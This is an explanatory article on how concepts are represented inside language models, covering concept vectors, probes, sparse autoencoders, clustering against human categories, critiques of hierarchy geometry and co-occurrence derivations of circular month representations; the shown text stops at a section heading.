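# Concept Clusters and Interventions in Language Models: What They Show About Reasoning and World Models

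## What is a concept inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. As the network processes a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, and researchers find that related ideas have similar lists. Researchers can also change the text a model produces by changing these numbers while it runs. People disagree about whether this is evidence that a language model reasons, that it has an internal picture of the world, or only that it has organised words by the contexts they appear in. A model contains no entry labelled "happy" or "spider", so the disagreement begins with what researchers mean when they say a model contains a concept.

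### One sentence on its way through a model

Given the unfinished sentence "the animal that spins webs has", the model splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Each vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector holds 4,096 numbers, according to *jspace-lenses*, a collection of analysis files for open models. At this stage, the vector for "has" is the same in every text.

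The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "has" can pick up something from "animal" and "webs". The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there:

vector after the layer = vector before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

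Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that computes nothing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the value of that vector at one token and one layer. If each of the six words is one token, Llama 3.1 8B produces 192 activations for this sentence, or about 786,000 numbers. The model turns the final layer's vector at the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

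Some of what happens in between is visible. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, traces the same words (with "FACT:" in front) through Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. One method it uses, the logit lens, converts the vector at a middle layer directly into words, skipping the remaining layers. At the lower layers this gives "been", "not" and "a", which commonly follow "has". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Another method, the Jacobian lens, first corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers. With it, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top.

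The prompt never mentions a spider, so the network has supplied it. But the two tools read the same activations and place the spider about five layers apart, so what an activation seems to contain depends partly on the tool used to read it.

### Making a concept vector

Both lenses work only for concepts that have a word in the model's vocabulary. For other concepts, and often for those with a word too, researchers build a vector by subtraction.

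Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Activations for stories about happy characters average (3, 1), and those for stories about all emotions average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), the concept vector for "happy", which is the direction in which happy stories differ from the rest. Its second number is zero because both averages have a 1 there. That shared value of 1 may reflect only that all of the texts are stories.

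Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at full scale in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, then averaged over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. The vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the main directions that accounted for half the variance in those activations, and removed these directions from every emotion vector. They think the vectors probably still reflect some accidental features of the stories.

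Such a vector depends on what researchers choose to subtract. Subtracting all emotional stories from happy stories leaves what is specific to happiness. Subtracting neutral text instead would also leave what emotional writing has in common. Both results could be called "the happiness vector", but they would point in different directions.

Researchers can use a vector as a probe by measuring how far a new activation extends along it. A probe is a simple predictor that estimates a property from activations, and researchers train most probes on labelled examples. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors on a message in which someone reports taking Tylenol for back pain. They varied only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the emotion readings changed with it. The vectors therefore respond to more than emotional vocabulary, though a learned link between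 large doses and alarmed writing could produce the same result.

To compare two concept vectors, the usual measure is cosine similarity. Multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part, so (2, 0) and (20, 0) have a cosine of 1. Here is the two-number example again with three more emotions, all figures invented:

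| Stories about | Average activation | After subtracting (1, 1) | Cosine with "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy characters | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| sad characters | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | −1 |
| surprised characters | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| calm characters | (1, −1) | (0, −2) | 0 |

The raw averages for "happy" and "surprised" would have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but all of it comes from the part that every story shares, so it doesn't show that the two concepts are related. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest value can be notable once the shared part is removed. A cluster is a group of concepts that are closer to one another than to the rest under a stated measure, such as cosine similarity.

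### Neurons, directions and learned features

Researchers build a concept vector for a concept they already have in mind. Many would rather find the units the network itself uses in its computation, but they disagree about what those units are.

Single neurons are the oldest candidate. A neuron is a hidden unit in an MLP. At each token it takes a single value and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that value, to the residual stream. A neuron therefore has a direction too, learned in training rather than chosen by a researcher. But many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to overlap.

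Sparse autoencoders were the answer to that. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the z's at zero

Each direction d is a feature, and z is how strongly it is active. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and also penalises using many features at once. It finds features without a preset list of concepts, and people or other models then name each one by looking at the texts on which it is active. Even a very large dictionary can miss many concepts. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that an autoencoder with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model also had information about small coffee shops there. Olah guessed that at least a hundred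 times as many features were missing.

Activations for a family of concepts, such as the days of the week, can lie along a loop. A curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) find that autoencoders tend to break manifolds into fragments, and they want the whole manifold to count as the unit.

Some researchers have returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the well-known examples of superposition in image models. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive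 and negative values separately and estimates that roughly 90% have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. The figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as a single job.

Two more detailed studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of a larger Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, a password-cracking program and the authorship of a Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Their companion paper,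 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a direction that the right context switches on.

inneratom-ai (2026) replied within days in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which allowed the same 2.9% rise in error across 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Individual neurons may well be readable, but nobody can understand an explanation of one word that involves 286,000 of them.

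The dispute is unresolved, and some researchers are not waiting for it to be settled. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term programme of decomposing whole models into components, towards work of more immediate use for safety. Most current tools still rely on directions or learned features.

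### The linear representation hypothesis

Treating a concept as a direction is a substantial assumption. The idea goes back to arithmetic on word vectors, where king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for queen. Researchers now call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis, and Olah divided it into two parts in a 2024 piece for Anthropic.

Composition as addition means that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. In the invented example, a pleasant surprise would be (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). Intensity as scaling means that a concept's vector keeps its direction but gets longer when the concept is more strongly present, or perhaps when there is more confidence that it is present. Mild happiness would be (1, 0). Olah gives the example of an ambiguous reference to Monday, for which the "Monday" vector tends to be shorter.

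Olah notes that a linear concept can have more than one dimension. A loop representing the days of the week can satisfy both parts of the definition, as long as one can add it to other features and each point on it keeps its meaning as it moves towards or away from zero.

If the linear representation hypothesis held everywhere, subtracting averages would isolate real components of the model. Steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept vector while the model runs, would turn one concept up and leave the others alone. The main evidence for the hypothesis is that simple probes and steering often work, but the design of the network does not guarantee that it holds. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that a vector added at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers respond in non-linear ways, so the final change need not resemble the original one.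 Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports steering experiments in which both parts of the hypothesis fail.

### Readable, close together, in use

Researchers ask three different questions about a concept in a model: whether a probe can read it from the activations, whether similar concepts lie close together, and whether the model uses any of this to produce its output. People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to all three.

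The answers can disagree. In the table above, a probe could read "happy" and "surprised" equally well although their vectors are at right angles, so a probe's success doesn't show that two concepts are close together. It also doesn't show that the model uses them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes and sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scan study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) Probes can work on such networks because random layers scramble the information in a sentence without destroying it, and a probe can learn to undo some of the scrambling.

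Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, not just an accurate probe. *J-Space* describes one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the model changed its answer from 8 to 6 when asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has. Interventions can also suffer from the dead-salmon problem, and Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can produce false findings.

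### Three readings of the evidence

On the structured-association reading, activations do no more than organise words and contexts by what tends to occur together. The simplest case is a model with no layers. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can learn only which token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A world model is internal structure that tracks the state of some domain and that the language model uses to produce its outputs. If a language model with a world model read a story in which Ana carries her keys from the kitchen to the car, its activations would represent the keys' current location. If a researcher changed that representation, the language model would answer differently when asked where the keys are.

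Reasoning, in the narrow sense used here, means computing an intermediate result internally and using it to reach a further result. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example of (3 + 4) × 2, where the natural method is to first compute 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

These readings are compatible, and different ones can be true for different tasks. In the spider sentence, a model might reach "eight" by association, without first computing "spider", because texts about web-spinning animals often mention eight legs. Or it might compute "spider" and use that to get "eight", which would count as reasoning even if the link from spiders to eight legs is itself an association learned from text. A model that reasons this way about spiders may still use word-pair statistics to complete "Barack".

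## How do researchers test whether similar concepts cluster?

To test whether a model groups birds with birds and furniture with furniture, researchers must decide which words to feed in, where in the network to look, what to subtract, how to measure distance, how to form groups, and what to compare the groups with. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide a real cluster or create a false one.

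### Choosing the words and the place to look

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses words from three 1970s psychology studies in which people rated how well each item fitted a category. A robin, for example, is a very typical bird. The combined list has 1,049 items in 34 categories. These categories predate language models by decades, so nobody could have fitted them to a model's clusters.

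The team tested more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and took two kinds of vector for each item. The first was the input embedding, which the model looks up before any layer runs. To get the second, they put the item into a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin" and recorded the activations at every layer. Many items split into several tokens (2.2 on average in the Llama models), so they averaged over each item's tokens. On eight of the models, they also tried eight sentence templates and four ways of combining tokens, to check that the outcome didn't depend on one wording.

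Other researchers build a vector for a topic from whole passages about it, rather than from a single noun such as "robin". Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied 201 mathematical concepts, such as "group" and "metric space". A model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and Gangloff averaged the last-token activations across those texts to get the concept's vector.

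### Subtracting what every activation shares

Suppose two concepts have opposite vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their cosine similarity is −1. If the model adds the same offset, (0, 10), to every activation, the vectors become (1, 10) and (−1, 10). Their dot product is −1 + 100 = 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is now 99/101, or about 0.98. The difference between the vectors is unchanged, but by this measure they look almost identical.

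Real activations have the same problem. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found activations crowd into a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. A few dimensions with very large variance cause this, and they often track how common a token is.

Researchers usually correct for this by centring the vectors, which means subtracting the average over all the items, as with the emotion vectors. Centring turns (1, 10) and (−1, 10) back into (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Gangloff subtracts the average of all 201 concepts from each vector.

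Centring also has a drawback, because it makes the cosine between two concepts depend on everything else on the list. If the list contains only two concepts, their centred vectors always point in opposite directions, because the average lies halfway between them. "Joy" and "delight" would therefore look as opposed as "joy" and "grief". A longer list weakens this effect, but the cosine still depends on the other concepts. For example, adding a hundred words for furniture would usually make "robin" and "penguin" look more alike.

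Researchers can also measure the straight-line distance between two points. A shared offset doesn't affect this distance, so the two points above are 2 apart both before and after the shift. But a dimension that varies a lot can dominate the distance even if it has nothing to do with meaning. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *The Geometry of Concepts* when they looked for parallelograms such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, where the step from country to capital should be the same each time. At first they found mostly noise. In the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, the main direction of variation among these steps tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names.

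The researchers removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, and the parallelograms became much cleaner. But because the method uses the group labels, it would make the groups look somewhat cleaner in any data. Testing on word pairs that weren't used to choose the directions would be stricter.

### Forming groups and scoring them

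K-means is the most common way to form groups. The researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the items. It assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until no item changes group. Take four items at positions 1, 2, 8 and 9 on a line, with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round the groups are {1} and {2, 8, 9}, so the centres move to 1 and about 6.3. Position 2 is now nearer to the first centre, so the groups become {1, 2} and {8, 9} and stay the same after that.

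Hierarchical clustering starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until all the items form one tree. Researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance, but they still have to decide where to cut the tree.

The next step is to compare the groups with human categories. The groups have no names (cluster 7 might hold the birds), so researchers measure how much knowing an item's cluster reduces their uncertainty about its category. This quantity is the mutual information:

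MI = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [ p(u, v) / ( p(u) p(v) ) ]

Here p(u, v) is the share of items in both cluster u and category v, p(u) is the share in cluster u, p(v) is the share in category v, and the sum runs over every pair of cluster and category.

Raw mutual information is easy to inflate. Put each of the 1,049 items in a cluster of its own, and the cluster gives away the item and therefore its category. The score is then as high as it can be, although nothing is grouped with anything. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the average score that one would get by shuffling the items among clusters of the same sizes:

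AMI = (MI − expected MI) / ( ½[H(clusters) + H(categories)] − expected MI)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about which group an item belongs to. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. If each of the 1,049 items is its own cluster, shuffling makes no difference, so the expected mutual information equals the actual mutual information and AMI is 0.

A small example shows how much correcting for chance changes the score. Robin, sparrow, chair and table can be split into two pairs in three ways. Separating birds from furniture gives 1 bit of mutual information with the true categories, and the other two splits give 0 bits, so a random split averages a third of a bit. After the correction, the right split scores 1 and the wrong ones score −0.5.

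### How well do the clusters match human categories?

Shani and colleagues ran k-means with k set to the number of human categories. Every model's clusters matched those categories better than chance. The adjusted mutual information (AMI) between clusters and categories averaged about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. The second figure is slightly inflated because they picked the best layer using the same items, but repeated runs of the clustering gave nearly the same scores. Most of the match with human categories is therefore already present before the network processes any context.

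Model size made little difference in English. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, from 2013 and 2014, came close to the best scores of the modern models. These are static word embeddings, which are lookup tables with one fixed vector per word. They can't reason, yet they have much the same clusters. Clusters that match human categories are therefore weak evidence for reasoning or a world model, though they are compatible with both.

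Within categories, the models matched human judgments much less closely. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, and the static embeddings did better than most text-generating models. The layers that separated categories best matched the typicality ratings less closely than the input embeddings did.

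They conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss the gradations that make categories useful to people. Their test is narrow, because it only checks whether typicality appears in the cosine between an item and its category name. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the activations of Meta's LLaMA3-70B to predict human ratings of items on particular features, such as how fast an animal is. The median correlation was 0.82 over 52 combinations of category and feature. So activations can hold a good deal of graded knowledge that a plain cosine doesn't capture.

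Shani and colleagues also scored each grouping on a trade-off between how much the clusters specify about individual items and how far the items in each cluster spread out. The models' clusters scored better than human categories, which the researchers interpret as a preference for compression over nuance. Some of that advantage comes from the procedure, because k-means makes the spread within clusters in a model's space as small as it can, and the people who sorted the items weren't trying to do that.

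The clusters form early in training. Across 57 snapshots of the open model OLMo-7B, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. After that it rose slowly, while the best layer moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

### Comparing similarities pair by pair

Once "robin", "sparrow" and "penguin" are in the same cluster, AMI doesn't reflect which two are closest. Representational similarity analysis keeps this information by using the distance between every pair of items, which for thirty concepts means 435 pairs. Researchers list these distances in the model, list them again according to people, and correlate the two lists. Because only the distances are compared, the two sides can have different numbers of dimensions, and one of them can be another model or a set of brain scans.

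An early study found that GPT-3's similarity judgments depended on the task used to measure them. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) estimated similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two words was more similar to a third, and rating pairs. The human data came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and from Americans two decades later, yet the distances from one task accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in another. Pair ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3 accounted for less than half of the variation in its answers on the other two tasks. The researchers proposed that GPT-3 might have no stable core of concepts.

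Later work found more stable similarities between concepts, at least for activations. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B a few descriptions, each followed by the matching word, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the activation from which the model predicted "moon". The resulting vector represents a meaning instead of a spelling, so the two senses of "bat" can have different vectors. They then changed the examples and compared the tables of similarities. The table from one example correlated at 0.80 with the table from 120 examples, and the table from 24 examples correlated at 0.97. This shows that similarities between concepts can stay largely the same when the context changes. It doesn't overturn the GPT-3 result, because the task stayed the same.

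Among the open models tested, those with a layout more like LLaMA3-70B's also did better on language understanding and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't establish that the layout supports the reasoning, because larger models with more training data tend to score higher on both, which would produce the correlation even if the layout didn't help.

### Which two are more alike?

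Many studies use triplets because people find it easier to choose which of two items is more similar to a third than to rate similarity with a number. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used 2,539 word triplets. For each, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The researchers took each of 32 models' answers to be the word with the higher cosine similarity to the third. At their best layers, several models, including one with only 450 million parameters, agreed with the majority of people 82% of the time, compared with 82% for the average person and 50% for guessing.

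The title refers to a case where most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer to "cat", but "rat" was closer in all the models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). "Cat" and "rat" fit into many of the same sentences, so a method that only compares contexts would also put them close together. The fact that "rat" was closer than the associated word "meow" therefore doesn't show that models go beyond association.

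A model's answers don't always reflect the similarities in its activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, the activations matched the human majority on 80% of triplets, but when Linhardt and colleagues asked the model in words, it gave the majority answer only 48% of the time. This small model therefore made little use of that similarity when answering. How clearly a model favoured one word also correlated only weakly, below 0.4, with how far people agreed, so the geometry didn't reflect human doubt very well.

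Xu and colleagues used a harder set of triplets, in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. They compared LLaMA3-70B with FastText, a static embedding, and with DeConf, which has a separate vector for each sense of a word:

| Comparison with people | FastText | DeConf | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings for word pairs | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Odd-one-out choices predicted | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
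| Items assigned to the right category | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

The language model is ahead on every row. Shani and colleagues found that static embeddings nearly matched the best models, but they tested bare nouns in sentences like "This is a robin", which give a network little information beyond the word itself. A description requires the network to combine several words into one meaning, which a static embedding can't do.

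People disagree on the odd-one-out task, so their choices can be predicted at most about 67.7% of the time, while guessing gets 33.3%. LLaMA3-70B's accuracy is a little over halfway from guessing to this limit, and FastText's is about 30% of the way. LLaMA3-70B did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture. Some of this gap was to be expected, since people saw pictures and the model had only text.

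### Regions of code and mathematics

Nobody has sorted the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder into human categories. Li and colleagues instead grouped the features by when they are active, then tested whether features in the same group also point in similar directions.

In one study, researchers ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted how often each pair of about 16,000 features was active in the same block. When they used only these counts to sort the features into two groups, one group was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three groups, the English features split roughly into those active on short messages and dialogue and those active on long scientific papers. The researchers call these groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain.

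To test whether these groups matched the features' geometry, the researchers clustered the same features again by cosine similarity and computed the adjusted mutual information between the two groupings. The score was 954 standard deviations above the value for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it beat one that used random directions by 74 standard deviations.

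Those figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the pattern is, because with 16,000 features even a faint agreement would lie many standard deviations from zero. The test also used a weak alternative, that features are scattered at random, so the regions could still reflect nothing more than topic.

### Pictures, group counts and names

Most people see these regions as coloured islands in a picture. The two usual methods for drawing them, t-SNE and UMAP, place high-dimensional points on a flat page, keeping near neighbours close where possible. At most three points can all be equally far apart on a flat surface, but 2,305 can in a space with 2,304 dimensions (as in Gemma 2 2B), so some points must end up closer on the page than they are in the model. The sizes of the islands and the gaps between them mean little, and with some settings even random points form clumps. A picture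 can suggest a cluster, but the test has to use the original vectors, as Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both did.

K-means will find 34 clusters even in pure noise if k is set to 34. Shani and colleagues took k from the human data beforehand, which removes the temptation to try several values and report the best. Where no outside number exists, the clusters that appear depend on the researcher's choice of k. For example, the Gemma features have a region for dialogue when k is 3 but not when k is 2.

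Naming the groups can also mislead, because a name chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any group. Li and colleagues named each lobe after checking which kinds of document activated it, which is better than guessing from a few examples. Even so, their group for "short messages and dialogue" covers both chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and someone else might have called it "speech". Researchers can test a name by using it to predict which new documents will activate the lobe.

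### Shapes that nonsense also produces

Researchers disagree most sharply about how models represent categories and hierarchies. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the categories of a concept form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner per category, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. They also reported that hierarchies appear as right angles. The vector for "bird" equals the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part, so one could change "bird" to "fish" without weakening "animal". They measured the angles after whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

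Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the published code on categories filled with unrelated objects. These nonsense categories also formed polytopes with the same right angles. Ordinary animal categories did too, even when the team replaced the model's trained word vectors with random ones. "Joy" came out perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

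They give two reasons. First, any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and any four that aren't on one plane form a tetrahedron, so a polytope is the default result. Second, random directions in the model's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

Averaging can also produce right angles. For example, if the three members of a meaningless category have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Subtracting this average from the first member gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which has a cosine of 0 with the average. The difference between the "child" and its "parent" is therefore at a right angle to the parent, whatever the three words mean.

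In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) gave each child concept a wrong parent as a control, and the right angles disappeared. They would also disappear in the nonsense example, where a word from outside the category, perpendicular to all three members, gives a cosine of −0.5 instead of 0. Swapping parents breaks the link between an average and the words that went into it, so this control can't distinguish a meaningful category from an arbitrary one. Researchers can test for that difference by comparing the real category with a made-up one of the same size.

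*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) also reports the right angles, at every layer, along with an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child concepts. Gangloff didn't find right angles among mathematical concepts, even with the method of Park and colleagues. Gangloff's vectors for a structure and for its more general parent come from separate sets of texts, so the parent isn't an average over its children. The absence of right angles there fits the idea that averaging causes some of the effect, though mathematics also differs from animals in other ways.

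Gangloff also tested whether concept vectors show which of two concepts is more general. Clustering can't show this, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, whereas every abelian group is a group but not every group is abelian. Gangloff therefore measured how strongly texts about one structure scored on the other's vector, in both directions, for 520 pairs in which one structure includes the other. The scores fell steadily as structures became less closely related, but they did not show which structure was more general. Texts about the narrower concept scored higher on the broader concept's vector than the reverse in only 54% to 59% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The models do contain this information, although the concept vectors leave it out. In the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, a probe for whether statements such as "x is a group" were true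 separated true statements from near misses almost perfectly.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the particular directions whitening uses matter. If they do, whitening should help carry a concept vector from one language to another. The researchers built fake versions of the transformation that stretched the space by the same amounts but along random directions, and compared them with the real one across 17 models and four language pairs. This is called a matched-spectrum test, because the list of stretching factors (the spectrum) stays the same. The real version beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases and the fake one in 51.0%. The test measured transfer between languages, not clustering, and neither version improved much on plain alignment, so there was little benefit to explain. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that whitening reveals the directions a model uses for concepts.

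One finding about hierarchies has stronger support. Nava and Wyart studied the vectors of individual words, without averaging over categories, in small family trees from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. In Gemma 2B, the directions along which the words vary most tend to follow the tree from coarse to fine. For a tree of organisms, an early direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The match fell sharply when they shuffled which word went with which vector. They then built vectors from a formula that assumes only that words closer together in the tree occur together more often in text. Those vectors had the same coarse-to-fine order and nearly the same right angles between parent and child.

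## Why do related concepts end up close together?

Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors because a model has to make similar predictions from them. "Lemon" and "lime", for example, both tend to appear near "juice", "peel" and "tree". In the simplest models, each word has one vector, each possible neighbour has another, and the dot product of the two is the neighbour's score. Whenever "juice" appears near "lemon" or "lime", training moves that word's vector a little towards the one for "juice". The vectors for "lemon" and "lime" therefore end up pointing in much the same direction, even if no sentence mentions both.

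This explains clusters, but not the more specific shapes inside models, such as the loops formed by weekdays and months. In 2026, researchers derived several of these shapes from word counts alone.

### From word counts to coordinates

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a result that Karkada proved with other colleagues in 2025. It shows that training static embeddings such as word2vec approximately fits a table with one entry for each pair of words:

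M(i, j) = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1), where r = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

The ratio r compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would by chance. If each word has a probability of one in a thousand, the pair would occur by chance one time in a million. If it actually occurs three times in a million, r is 3 and M is 1. Pairs at chance level have M = 0, and M lies between −2 and 2.

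Training brings the dot product of each pair of word vectors as close to the pair's entry in the table M as the number of dimensions allows. The best solution uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives every word one coordinate. When there are fewer dimensions than words, the best solution keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

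### Four seasons on a circle

Karkada and colleagues' central assumption is that how strongly two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. This symmetry means that January and February should co-occur about as strongly as November and December, as they do on Wikipedia.

Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Suppose that each season has a co-occurrence strength of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

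| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2, so multiplying the table by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2, 2, 2, 2). This means that (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same value for all four seasons, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Multiplying by (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, returns the same vector, so its eigenvalue is 1. The contrast between spring and autumn, (0, 1, 0, −1), also has eigenvalue 1. The last pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), gives all zeros, so it contributes nothing.

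After scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue, the seasons have these coordinates:

| | Shared | Winter against summer | Spring against autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Summer | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The dot products reproduce the original table. For example, the dot product for winter and spring is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. Centring removes the shared column, and the other two columns place the seasons at equal distances around a circle, in calendar order. The circle comes only from the co-occurrence strengths in the table.

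Twelve months work the same way but have more coordinates. The first pair of coordinates rises and falls once a year, the next pair twice a year, and so on. On Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and for that case Karkada and colleagues derive the size of the nth wave:

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

Here σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. Faster waves are smaller, so the once-a-year wave produces the main shape, a circle, and the twice-a-year wave bends it into a saddle, like a Pringle crisp. Historical years don't wrap around from 2020 to 1700, so the same approach predicts an open curve with ripples for them.

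### How well this fits a large language model

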